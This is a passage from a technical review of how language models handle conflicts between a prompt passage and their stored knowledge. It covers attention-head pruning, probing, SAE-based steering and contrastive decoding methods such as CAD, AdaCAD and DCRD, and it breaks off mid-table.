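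Changing the prompt had a similar effect. When the false sentence said "the entity pictured" beside an image, the model answered questions about named subjects from memory more often. It answered questions about pictures from memory less often if they used the same image, but this effect was weaker with a different photograph of the same subject. The passage seems to interfere with recall only when the model's early layers can match the passage's subject to the question's.

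The order of the text also matters here, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Paraselli and colleagues always put the false sentence before the subject in the question. In Jin and colleagues' sentence "The capital of France is Rome", the first mention of France comes before Rome, so the model's representation of France there can't reflect the false answer. The MLP blocks at that position can still retrieve Paris, and attention can later carry it to the last token.

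### What attention brings to the last token

Jin and colleagues found evidence that GPT-2 XL does use that first mention. They blocked attention from the last token to one part of the prompt at a time, over a window of about nine layers. In early to middle layers, blocking the relation in the question ("the capital of") reduced the probability of the original answer. Blocking the question's subject had the same effect in somewhat later layers. The last token therefore receives the question's relation and subject before it receives either city.

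In still later layers, when the model was going to answer Paris, blocking attention to "Rome" in the false sentence made Paris more probable, while blocking attention to "France" in the same sentence made it less probable. The false sentence thus supplies both answers, Rome as a word to copy and Paris through the stored facts that "France" brings up. The question's mention of France also contributed some stored knowledge. These results are causal evidence that attention carries both answers.

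When Jin and colleagues added a true sentence to the prompt alongside the false one, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6 percent of the time. At the last token, the model now copied the answer from the true sentence instead of drawing it from the country's name. An answer that matches the model's stored knowledge can therefore come from the prompt whenever the prompt also contains it, which is common when a search system supplies several documents.

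Jin and colleagues looked for the attention blocks that supply the city by decoding each block's output at the last token with the output head and checking whether the top word matched the model's final answer. Attention outputs matched far more often than MLP outputs, and the matches occurred mostly in layers 24 to 48 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. This evidence is only correlational. It shows where the answer's name appears in attention outputs, while the blocking experiments show that the model needs information from those positions.

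### Memory heads and context heads

Each attention block has several attention heads, which attend to earlier tokens separately and whose outputs are added together. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads. Jin and colleagues ranked them by how sensitive the memory answer and the context answer were to each head's output, and took the top 5 percent of each ranking, about 60 heads. They called the two groups memory heads and context heads. When decoded at the last token, the memory heads mostly produced the stored capital, and the context heads mostly produced the capital from the passage. Both groups were in the middle to late layers.

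The ranking relied on gradients, which mix one head's influence with that of others. For their intervention, named PH3, they therefore used path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one head's effect:

1. Run the prompt with the false sentence and store the output of every head.
2. Run it again with a placeholder for an unknown word where "Rome" was, and store those outputs too.
3. Run the original prompt with every head held at its value from step 1, except for one head, which takes its value from step 2.

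The score for the head is the resulting loss of support for the context answer, averaged over prompts:

$$S_c = \mathbb{E}\big[(P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})) - (\tilde{P}(\text{Rome}) - \tilde{P}(\text{Paris}))\big]$$

Here $P$ is a probability in the original run and $\tilde{P}$ is the corresponding probability in the patched run. If Rome falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and Paris rises from 0.30 to 0.40, the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.05 and the head scores 0.25. A negative score means the head works against the context answer. To make a model follow the passage, PH3 sets the outputs of the lowest-scoring heads to zero. To make it follow memory, PH3 uses a similar score for the memory answer to choose which heads to remove.

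Across eight models from the GPT, OPT, Pythia and Llama 2 families, pruning one set of attention heads raised the average share of memory answers on capitals from 49.7 to 93.7 percent. Pruning the other set raised the share of context answers from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. Jin and colleagues used development data to choose how many heads to prune in each model. Written instructions were much less effective at increasing memory answers. Asking GPT-2 XL to rely on its memory cut its memory answers from 59.2 to 12.5 percent, while the pruning method, PH3, raised them to 97.9 percent.

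This is strong causal evidence that some heads push the answer toward memory and others toward the passage, but weaker evidence for Jin and colleagues' further proposal that each head has only one function. They identified the heads using questions about capitals, and pruning them worked less well on some other facts. Pruning to favor memory raised the share of GPT-2 XL's answers that came from memory from 42.2 to 74.4 percent on questions about languages, but only from 41.5 to 53.1 percent on questions about continents.

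In GPT-J, pruning heads to favor the context on continent questions cut memory answers from 43.2 to 8.0 percent but raised context answers only from 56.8 to 64.9 percent. The remaining 27 percent of answers matched neither source, up from zero before pruning. Removing the heads that supported memory had also removed something the model needed to give the passage's answer.

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for such results. It found that a single model component can influence the use of both context and memory, which it calls the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit for Rome and 1 to the logit for Paris. It looks like a context head because its net effect favours Rome by 1, but pruning it removes support for both cities. On another prompt, the same head might add more to Paris than to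 Rome. A ranking by net effect doesn't show the separate contributions or how they vary between prompts.

The paper's method, JuICE, steers a model toward either source by running it twice, without changing its weights. Within a single run, changing a head in a lower layer changes the input to every head above it, so a head that favoured memory in the untouched model may no longer do so. With two runs, a method can collect the heads' outputs from an unmodified first pass and make its changes in the second. The paper reports better results than earlier methods across 11 datasets and six model architectures, and gives a theoretical analysis of why two runs help when components serve both sources.

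Both accounts can be true of the same model. The heads that Jin and colleagues studied differ clearly enough in their average effect that pruning shifts most answers about capitals. If so, the labels "memory head" and "context head" describe whether a head favors the stored or the contextual answer on a certain kind of prompt, not what information it carries.

### A conflict signal in the middle layers

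While attention collects evidence for both cities, the last token's hidden state also begins to differ depending on whether the two sources agree. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*. They gave Llama-3-8B questions with passages that supported or contradicted its stored answer, and trained a probe at each layer to tell the two cases apart before the model generated anything. The main results used NQSwap, a dataset of real passages with swapped names.

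The probes did no better than chance in the lowest layers. Their accuracy began to rise around layer 8 of 32, peaked at about 90 percent at layers 13 and 14, and then declined slightly up to the last layer. Probes on the separate attention and MLP outputs lost much more accuracy after layer 14. This suggests that later blocks add little new information about the conflict and that the residual stream mostly carries forward existing information. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, found the same rise toward the middle layers in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

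Those probes may partly be detecting the odd wording that swapped names can produce. They might also partly learn whether the model is about to depart from its stored answer, because the model mostly gives that answer when the passage agrees with it and often gives a different one when the passage disagrees.

A second set of probes, used only on prompts that contained a conflict, predicted which source Llama-3-8B would follow. These probes performed best at layer 16, two or three layers after the conflict probes. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model chooses a source after it has registered the conflict. That order is plausible, but a probe's accuracy peaks at the layer where a property is easiest to read, which may be well after the property begins to affect the computation. The two sets of probes also used different comparisons, and one could be harder than the other.

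The distribution of values in the hidden state also differed from about layer 20 to layer 30. It was more skewed when the model went on to give the context answer, with a few coordinates accounting for more of the total. The model may already be preparing a particular answer by then, so the skew could be a result of the choice rather than its cause.

### Predicting the source from small models

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues tested whether a probe's prediction carries over from one kind of fact to another in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024). Each prompt gave a false statement, then repeated it without its last part, as in "Bill Gates is the founder of Apple. Bill Gates is the founder of". They sorted the relations into eight groups, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the remaining one, with equal numbers of context and memory answers. A probe that had only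 memorised facts about capitals would therefore fail on questions about manufacturers.

In Pythia-1.4B, a probe at layer 15 of 24 predicted the source correctly 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probe used activations at the last token of the relation ("of" in the example), where the model generates the answer. Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B showed a similar pattern. MLP activations predicted the source better than attention outputs did in these tests. This is compatible with Jin and colleagues' result, because a block's activations can help predict which source the model will use without identifying the answer itself.

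The probes could partly predict the source even at the false object, "Apple", before the sentence had begun to repeat. The source may already have been decided by then, or the hidden state may reflect how familiar the subject is. Tighidet and colleagues found that memory answers were more common for subjects that appear often in a large training corpus, so a probe that detected only familiarity would have some success. Probes on the first token of the prompt scored at chance, as they should, but this check doesn't exclude familiarity, because the first token of a longer name may not identify the subject.

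Tighidet and colleagues had to discard many context answers to balance the data because memory answers were scarce. Accuracy varied depending on which ones they discarded, with a standard deviation of up to 11 points. They also made the false statements deliberately improbable, such as placing Harare in Florida. They describe their results as correlations and call for interventions to explain them.

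### Changing the source with SPARE

Zhao and colleagues supplied such an intervention with a method named SPARE. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of many possible features, most of them switched off at any one time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i f_i$$

Each $f_i$ is a fixed direction, $z_i \geq 0$ is how strongly it is present, and $b$ is a constant vector. SPARE collects hidden states from conflict prompts, separates them by whether the model gave the context answer or the memory answer, and selects the features whose strength best predicts which answer the model gave. It then records a typical strength for each selected feature, $z_{C,i}$ if the feature goes with context answers and $z_{M,i}$ if it goes with memory answers.

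To steer toward memory, the method removes context features and adds memory features, without taking away more than is present or adding more than the typical amount:

$$z_i^{-} = \min(z_i, z_{C,i}), \qquad z_i^{+} = \max(z_{M,i} - z_i, 0)$$

$$h' = h + \alpha\Big(\sum_i z_i^{+} f_i - \sum_i z_i^{-} f_i\Big)$$

To steer the model toward memory, SPARE might subtract 2 from a context feature with strength 3 and a typical value of 2, and add 3 to a memory feature with strength 1 and a typical value of 4. It scales the whole edit by $\alpha$. Swapping the two sets of features steers the model toward the context instead.

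Zhao and colleagues edited the activations at the last prompt token in layers 13 to 16 of Llama-3-8B. On NQSwap, steering toward memory raised memory answers from 26.6 to 47.5 percent, and steering toward context raised context answers from 42.7 to 77.7 percent. Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results, and steering toward memory was harder in every model. The edit had to both remove the unwanted source's features and add those of the wanted source. With removal alone, the model gave neither answer, and addition alone did worse than no edit. In tests on single layers of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, editing the middle layers gave the most control.

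The experiment shows that features in the middle layers can change whether the model follows the context or its stored knowledge. It also casts doubt on the idea that a model first detects a conflict and then chooses a source in a separate step. An edit toward memory at layer 15 immediately made the conflict probe worse at distinguishing the edited states from states without a conflict, while an edit toward the context made it better. The passage still contradicted stored knowledge in both cases, so a pure measure of contradiction should not have changed. Either the model represents conflict and the favoured source with overlapping features, or the probe had partly learned to detect which source was favoured, as its training labels would allow.

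### When the conflict is between two passages

The depth at which a probe finds a conflict also depends on what the conflict is about. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, studied passages that disagree with each other rather than with the model's stored knowledge. Their six types of conflict include claims from different dates, documents about different people with the same name, misinformation, and faulty reasoning. They trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate conflicting sets of passages from consistent ones, and repeated the main analyses on GPT-OSS-20B.

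Probes detected most types of conflict with an AUC above 0.85 in the middle to late layers. Conflicts over dates and shared names became detectable earliest, and conflicts over reasoning and misinformation later. Signals for differences of perspective peaked in the middle layers and then weakened, while those for differences in level of detail fell and rose again. Misinformation is the type closest to a context-memory conflict because stored knowledge can help identify the false passage, but the probes do not isolate that contribution. This variation across types is a reason to doubt that even one model has a single "conflict layer".

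Yang and colleagues also compared the model's hidden state for a full set of passages with its hidden states for each passage alone. At every layer, the combined state leaned toward the state for the first passage. If the model had weighted the passages equally, the combined state should have been near the average of the separate states. The model can therefore favor one piece of text in layers before the conflict is easy to detect, at least when both conflicting texts are in the prompt.

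Pushing the hidden states toward the average at every generated token raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on conflicts over dates from 19.5 to 38.7 percent. The same intervention raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on date conflicts only from 63.2 to 64.1 percent, but raised its accuracy on reasoning conflicts from 35.7 to 45.7 percent. The bias toward the first passage therefore has some causal effect on accuracy, but correcting it helps much more on some tasks than on others. It is unclear whether anything similar happens when a passage conflicts with stored knowledge, since stored knowledge has no position in the prompt.

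### What the last layers can still change

A candidate that leads in the middle layers can lose its lead by the final layer, as the logit-lens readings in *CoRect* showed. Those readings do not identify the blocks responsible. Jin and colleagues found that late MLP blocks hardly affected GPT-2 XL's answers, which suggests that the blocks responsible vary between models or between kinds of question.

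Entropy neurons are one possible late influence on the conflict. These MLP units write mostly into directions that have little direct effect on the output head's scores. They can make the model's probabilities more or less even while leaving the order of the candidates mostly intact. Earlier work had linked them to the attention heads that copy repeated text, so *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they restrain a model from copying a false statement out of the prompt.

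They looked only at the last layer and selected few neurons (12 of 8,192 in Phi-1.5). They fixed each one at its average value and checked whether the answer switched source. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of other neurons. The table gives the percentage of answers that became context answers, among memory answers and among answers that had matched neither source.

| Model | Memory to context: entropy neurons | Memory to context: random neurons | Neither to context: entropy neurons | Neither to context: random neurons |
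|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 0.2 |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that the neurons suppress context copying. The intervention supports some causal role, because the overall rate of switching in Phi-1.5, GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B was near the top of the range for random sets of neurons. But in four of the five models, the neurons mainly suppressed copying where the alternative was an answer that matched neither source. They noticeably prevented copying from replacing memory answers only in Mistral-7B. The total effect was small, with at most 1 percent of all prompts changing source in any model.

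The replacement value also matters a great deal. Fixing the neurons at a very high value instead of the average changed the source on 99.5 percent of prompts in Llama-3-8B, but this is more likely to reflect damage to the output than a change of preference.

A small effect is expected because the study used greedy decoding, and flattening the probabilities seldom changes which candidate comes first. These neurons might have a larger effect when answers are sampled. The effect is also much smaller than the one *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* reports from shuffling part of the hidden state in Qwen3-8B. That intervention changed a much larger part of the state, several layers below the top, where later layers could still use the information in it.

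### Comparing depths across models

Layer 15 is near the middle of Llama-3-8B but less than a third of the way up GPT-2 XL. To compare models, this section therefore divides each layer number by the model's total number of layers. Some papers count layers from zero, which can shift a value by up to 0.04.

| Event | Model and study | Layers | Fraction of depth | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
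| Conflict detectable | Llama-3-8B, Zhao and colleagues | rises from 8, peaks at 13–14 of 32 | 0.25, then 0.41–0.44 | Correlation |
| Source predictable | Llama-3-8B, Zhao and colleagues | peaks at 16 of 32 | 0.50 | Correlation |
| Source predictable | Pythia-1.4B, Tighidet and colleagues | best at 15 of 24 | 0.63 | Correlation |
| Source changed by editing | Llama-2-7B, SPARE | 12–15 of 32 | 0.38–0.47 | Intervention |
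| Source changed by editing | Llama-3-8B, SPARE | 13–16 of 32 | 0.41–0.50 | Intervention |
| Source changed by editing | Gemma-2-9B, SPARE | 23–25 and 29–31 of 42 | 0.55–0.60 and 0.69–0.74 | Intervention |
| Answer readable in attention outputs | GPT-2 XL, Jin and colleagues | mostly 24–48 of 48 | 0.50–1.00 | Correlation |

The effective layers are at similar depths in the three Llama models, counting the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in which Minder and colleagues reversed the answer by patching attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 (0.38 to 0.50 of its depth). This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the models share most of their design. In Gemma-2-9B, the effective layers start at 0.55, deeper than the whole Llama range, so "the middle layers" can refer to quite different depths in different models.

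In Llama-3-8B, the conflict signal and the source signal both peak within layers 13 to 16, where editing changes the favoured source. An edit there could act on the choice of source itself or on evidence the model is still processing. Distinguishing these would require editing successive layers and taking all three readings on the same prompts after each edit. If an edit changed the favoured source but left the conflict reading unchanged, the two would be separate in the model. Zhao and colleagues report both readings for only one edit, at layer 15, and the two changed together.

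## How the conflict passes from one token to the next

In the full-sentence answer about the tower, the model generates the city's name only at the eighth step, but the hidden states in the seven earlier columns may already lean toward Rome or Paris. That leaning can affect the eighth step through attention or through the tokens already chosen, and these two routes carry different information.

### What attention can read from an earlier column

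Attention doesn't read a whole hidden state. Each layer first converts the state that enters it into a key and a value, using matrices fixed in training. At a later token, attention compares that token's query with the earlier keys to set a weight for each earlier token, then adds up the values in those proportions. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out these steps for current models. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out the encoding of position, the key and value of token $j$ in layer $l$ are

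$$k_j^{l} = W_K^{l}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_j^{l-1}), \qquad v_j^{l} = W_V^{l}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_j^{l-1})$$

Layer $l$ computes the key and value for token $j$ from $h_j^{l-1}$, the state before layer $l$ adds its output. Later tokens can therefore read what layer $l$ writes at token $j$ only from layer $l+1$ upward. In Llama-3-8B, if layer 16 writes a leaning toward one answer, attention in layers 17 to 32 can read it at every later token. Only layer 32 can read what layer 31 writes. The output of layer 32 goes to the output head, so it can affect later tokens only through the token that is generated.

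This limits how much late components can affect a long answer. The entropy neurons that Tighidet and colleagues studied are in the last layer, so they can influence later steps only by changing a word of the text, which they seldom did under greedy decoding. SPARE edits features near the middle of Llama-3-8B, so about half of the model's layers can use them at later tokens.

Each time a leaning passes from one column to another, it also moves up at least one layer. If the column for "tower" picks up a leaning in layer 20, the next column can get it from "tower" only in layer 21 or above. The number of layers therefore limits how many columns a leaning can pass through in sequence, but in most models a long chain is unnecessary because the eighth column can attend directly to the first. Gemma-3-4B is a partial exception because attention in 29 of its 34 layers covers only a recent window of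 tokens, so only the other five layers allow direct attention over long distances.

A layer's key and value together contain fewer numbers than the hidden state they are computed from. Qasim and colleagues list 2,560 numbers in each hidden state of Gemma-3-4B, while the key and value that one layer computes from it have 2,048 between them. Some directions in the state must therefore be missing from that layer's keys and values, though another layer's, computed with different matrices, may still include them. Detecting a leaning toward Rome with a probe at the word "stands" therefore doesn't show that any later token receives it.

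### What the chosen token carries

The chosen token enters at the first layer, so every layer can process it. It carries much less information than a hidden state does. The input vector for "the" is the same whether "Rome" had a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 when the model wrote "the".

The emitted token carries information that attention to earlier columns cannot supply, namely which token was chosen. The decoding rule picks the token after the top layer has finished, so no hidden state in the column that produced it records the choice. This can matter a great deal under sampling. Suppose a model opens with "The" 80 percent of the time and with "Contrary" 20 percent of the time, and names Rome in 70 percent of the answers that open with "The" and 5 percent of those that open with "Contrary". Before the first token is drawn, the chance of Rome is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.57$. The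 draw changes that chance to 0.70 or 0.05, and later columns get the result from the text.

### The key-value cache is not a second memory

In normal use, the software stores each token's keys and values in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again at every step. Qasim and colleagues tested whether the cache holds any information, such as a record of the conflict, that the text does not. They had six models generate 30 tokens with the cache, then again without it, reprocessing the entire text at each step. Under greedy decoding, all 30 tokens matched in all six models. Generation without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

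The models had between 135 million and 4 billion parameters, and the test covered only 30 tokens, but the result follows from the equations above. Keys and values are fixed functions of hidden states, which are fixed functions of the text. When the researchers recomputed the stored vectors from the hidden states, the error was exactly zero in every layer with full attention. In the windowed layers of Gemma-3-4B, the values matched but the keys did not, because the position encoding there depends on where the window starts. A simple cache-free method that ignored this cut the model's accuracy on a common-sense test from 49.2 percent to 25.0 percent, about the level of guessing. The method failed because it left out position and masking rules, which gives no reason to think the cache holds extra knowledge.

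In another experiment, Qasim and colleagues gave a small model a question about the language of France, replaced its hidden states at one layer with those from a question about Australia's capital, and let it continue. The model output "Canberra" for every layer they tried. This result adds little to the equations, because once a layer's entire state is replaced, the remaining layers receive nothing from the original question.

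In a context-memory conflict, two unmodified runs with the same text up to a given point therefore have the same hidden states there, whether the model chose those words at high probability, drew them by luck, or was given them by a researcher. But if SPARE changes the state after layer 15 at the last prompt token, the keys and values from layer 16 upward include the change, and it continues to affect later tokens through the cache. Rebuilding the cache from the text would erase the change. Researchers who edit a single step therefore need to specify whether they kept the edited cache.

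### Answers that begin with the same word

Wording can postpone the visible choice even in a two-word answer. Suppose a passage claims that the capital of India is New York, and that "New", "York" and "Delhi" are one token each. Both candidates begin with "New", so the logits for the first token cannot separate them. The log-odds of two complete answers, $a$ and $b$, split into one contribution per token:

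$$\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \sum_t \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}) - \sum_t \log p(b_t \mid b_{<t})$$

Here $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of answer $a$ before position $t$, and every probability also depends on the prompt. If "New" has a probability of 0.9, and "York" and "Delhi" then have 0.7 and 0.2, the result is

$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.9} + \log\frac{0.7}{0.2} = 0 + 1.25 = 1.25$$

New York is 3.5 times as probable as New Delhi (0.63 against 0.18), and the whole difference comes from the second token. Similarly, "The tower stands in the centre of Rome" and the version that ends in "Paris" share their first seven words, so the whole difference in their probabilities comes from the eighth.

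We can't infer the hidden state from a zero at the first token. The model may already strongly favor New York when it writes "New", and a middle-layer probe could then detect that preference even though it doesn't appear in the logits for the next token.

Answers with different first tokens need care too. Suppose a passage moves the Statue of Liberty to Los Angeles, and the model gives "New" a probability of 0.5 and "Los" 0.4. If "Angeles" follows "Los" with a probability of 0.98, while "York" follows "New" with only 0.6 because "New Jersey" is also plausible, the two terms point in opposite directions:

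$$\log\frac{0.4}{0.5} + \log\frac{0.98}{0.6} = -0.22 + 0.49 = 0.27$$

Greedy decoding writes "New York" even though "Los Angeles" is the more probable complete answer (0.39 against 0.30). A study that scores only the first token would therefore report that the model favors memory. Alternative names cause a similar problem. If the model also gives "Delhi" alone a probability of 0.1, the total for the memory answer rises from 0.18 to 0.28, and "New York" goes from 3.5 times as probable as the memory answer to 2.25 times.

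### Running the model with and without the passage

In a long answer, it is rarely practical to list every sentence that might name either city. A common alternative compares complete next-token distributions. At each step, the researcher runs the model once with the passage $c$ and once without it, giving both runs the same question $x$ and the same answer so far, $y_{<t}$:

$$p_t^{\text{ctx}} = p(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}), \qquad p_t^{\text{mem}} = p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$$

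The distance between the distributions then serves as the measure of conflict. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each distribution with the average of the two, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p^{\text{ctx}} + p^{\text{mem}})$:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v p^{\text{ctx}}(v)\log_2\frac{p^{\text{ctx}}(v)}{m(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v p^{\text{mem}}(v)\log_2\frac{p^{\text{mem}}(v)}{m(v)}$$

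The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.60 to Rome, 0.30 to Paris and 0.10 to one other word with the passage, and 0.01, 0.95 and 0.04 without it, the divergence is about 0.41.

The divergence between the runs reflects any effect the passage has on the next token, whether or not there is a contradiction. Suppose the model gives Paris a probability of 0.50 without a passage and 0.95 with one that correctly places the tower in Paris. If we group all other words into one outcome, the divergence is 0.21, although the passage agrees with the model's stored knowledge.

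This comparison began as a way to change answers. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, or CAD, which exaggerates the passage's effect before choosing each token:

$$y_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,z_t^{\text{ctx}} - \alpha\,z_t^{\text{mem}}\big]$$

$z$ stands for the logits of each run and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight. When $\alpha = 0$, the formula gives ordinary decoding with the passage. Suppose the margin of Rome over Paris is −4 without the passage and −1 with it, so the passage narrows the gap but Paris still wins. The new margin is $(1+\alpha)(-1) - \alpha(-4) = -1 + 3\alpha$. This is +0.5 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and +2 with $\alpha = 1$, so either setting switches the answer to Rome.

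Shi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 for conflicts and 0.5 for summaries. On NQ-Swap, where the names in the passages are swapped, the share of answers that the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA took from the passage rose from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. The 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 already followed the passage 73.0 percent of the time and gained only about four points.

Wang and colleagues found that CAD disturbs the next-token probabilities about equally with and without a conflict, although in theory it does nothing when the passage has no effect on the next token. The rank correlation between ordinary decoding and CAD over the 20 leading tokens was 0.56 on conflicting passages and 0.57 on passages rewritten to agree with the model's own answer. For Llama3-70B, CAD raised accuracy from 51.6 to 79.6 percent on the conflicting passages and cut it from 88.2 to 64.0 percent on the rewritten ones. *Enhancing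 Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Monti and colleagues, 2024) reports similar losses on three ordinary question sets. All five of the large models in its main comparison did worse with CAD than with ordinary decoding on every set, and Llama-2-70B fell from 76.1 to 31.4 percent on one of them.

Part of the trouble is that removing the passage changes more than the evidence, because the prompt also becomes shorter and looks like a different kind of task. Zhao, Monti and colleagues used an irrelevant passage as the reference instead. They start from the logits without any passage and add the difference between the relevant and the irrelevant one:

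$$y_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big[z_t + \alpha(z_t^{\text{relevant}} - z_t^{\text{irrelevant}})\big]$$

Llama-2-70B then reached 81.7 percent on that set, using a weight that changed from token to token according to how confident the model was with and without the relevant passage. This applies to the output the same precaution that studies of hidden states take by using a matched control passage.

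### Letting the weight vary by token

AdaCAD keeps CAD's formula but uses the divergence itself as the weight at each token:

$$\alpha_t = \mathrm{JSD}(p_t^{\text{ctx}}, p_t^{\text{mem}})$$

AdaCAD leaves the logits almost unchanged where the runs agree. The highest weight within an answer averaged 0.45 on conflicting passages and 0.28 on agreeing ones, so the divergence is higher when there is a conflict but still well above zero when there isn't. With Llama3-70B, AdaCAD scored 62.8 percent on the conflicting set, losing most of CAD's gain, and 86.4 percent on the agreeing set, avoiding most of CAD's damage.

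Longer outputs also show the effect of neutral wording. Wang and colleagues plotted the divergence over the first five tokens of summaries by Llama3-70B. It started low and varied little, then rose. They suggest that summaries tend to open with generic words, which are about as probable without the source document as with it. To keep the method working at the start, they set a minimum weight of 0.3 for summaries. The sum over tokens predicts a low divergence at "The" if the answer has not yet reached a distinguishing word, and the hidden states can still lean strongly one way at that point.

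Whether AdaCAD helps overall depends on how many of the questions involve a conflict. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026), Jiang, Wu and colleagues retested it on four base models and found that it did worse on average than ordinary decoding on three of them, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported gains on all four of theirs. The two evaluations differ in more than the choice of questions. For Llama3-8B on the Natural Questions set, ordinary decoding scored 31.6 percent in the later study and 44.6 percent in the earlier one. Within the earlier study, however, Llama3-8B averages 62.9 percent with ordinary decoding and 62.6 percent with AdaCAD if NQ-Swap is left out, so its reported gain comes from NQ-Swap, which was built to contain conflicts.

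Jiang and colleagues also put these methods into one formula. If $\Delta^{\text{mem}}$ and $\Delta^{\text{ctx}}$ are the log-odds of Rome over Paris in the two runs, the decoder uses

$$\Delta(\tau) = (1-\tau)\,\Delta^{\text{mem}} + \tau\,\Delta^{\text{ctx}}$$

Setting $\tau$ to 0 gives the answer without the passage, and 1 gives ordinary decoding with it. CAD corresponds to $\tau = 1 + \alpha$. When the two runs prefer different cities, the preference switches at

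$$\tau^{*} = \frac{-\Delta^{\text{mem}}}{\Delta^{\text{ctx}} - \Delta^{\text{mem}}}$$

With values of −4 and +2, for instance, the switch comes at 0.67. This threshold is how much of the passage's effect it takes to switch the model away from the memory answer. When Jiang and colleagues raised $\tau$ from 0 to 0.75 in Llama3-8B, accuracy rose from 2 to 71 percent on questions where only the passage was right, and fell from 92 to 18 percent on questions where only memory was right.

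In the formula, any $\tau$ above 1 pushes the output further toward the passage, whether or not the passage is true. When memory was right and the passage wrong, every earlier contrastive method in the comparison scored below 3.5 percent, and ordinary decoding with the passage scored between 1 and 5.25 percent. Jiang and colleagues' method lowers $\tau$ below 1 at tokens where the run without the passage is more confident, which raised the score to between 15.8 and 33.3 percent. Confidence only roughly tracks truth, but the result shows that the memory answer can often still be recovered from the run without the passage.

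### DCRD

Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding (DCRD), from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, sets its weights from attention instead. For each attention head, it compares the average attention that context tokens receive, $A_c$, with the average that generated tokens receive, $A_o$:

$$S = \frac{A_o}{A_c + A_o}$$

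A small trained classifier takes these scores from all heads and predicts whether the input contains a conflict. If it predicts none, the model uses greedy decoding. Otherwise DCRD contrasts the runs with and without the passage, as CAD does, with a weight that depends on $\hat{s}$, the mean of the scores:

$$\alpha_{\text{adj}} = \frac{\alpha}{1 + \lambda\hat{s}}$$

Zhou and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ to 1. Since $\hat{s}$ lies between 0 and 1, the weight can vary only between 0.5 and 1, a narrower range than AdaCAD's. They call the score "contextual fidelity" and lower the weight when it is high, reasoning that a model already attending to the passage needs less help. But in the printed equation, the score is high when the model attends to the generated text instead. The classifier can learn to use the scores either way, but the weight formula works as described only if a high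 score means attention to the passage. Either the printed equation has the two quantities swapped, or the weight moves in the opposite direction to the one they describe.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with GPT-4o judging the answers. The averages cover six question sets, of which three contain deliberate conflicts.

| Model | NQ-Swap: greedy | NQ-Swap: AdaCAD | NQ-Swap: DCRD | Average: greedy | Average: AdaCAD | Average: DCRD |
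|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 36.5 | 46.1 | 54.2 | 56.9 | 64.1 | 71.4 |
| Llama2-13B | 36.4 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 72.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 47.2 | 58.3 | 65.3 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 77.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.6 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 62.8 | 66.1 |

These are large gains, but DCRD doesn't always score highest. AdaCAD beat it by six points on one dataset with Mistral-7B, and greedy decoding did slightly better on another with Llama3-8B.

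DCRD's per-token weight seems to account for little of its improvement over CAD. On ConflictKG, a dataset that Zhou and colleagues built, Llama2-7B scored 77.5 percent with CAD's fixed weight, 78.6 percent with DCRD's variable weight on every input, and 81.1 percent once the classifier sent some inputs to greedy decoding. The classifier was right 84.7 percent of the time, but it needs suitable training data. With the classifier trained on NQ-Swap instead, the full method scored 76.9 percent on ConflictKG, slightly below plain CAD, although Zhou and colleagues say it still outperformed existing methods. These results are stronger evidence that attention patterns can reveal which inputs contain a conflict than that DCRD's weights track the conflict from token to token.

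### When both runs contain the answer

All these comparisons give both runs the same generated text so far. Once the model has written "Rome", the run without the passage also has "Rome" in its input. The example below uses invented figures for the sentence "The tower is in Rome, Italy".

| Token written | Probability with passage | Probability without passage | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
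| The | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| tower | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
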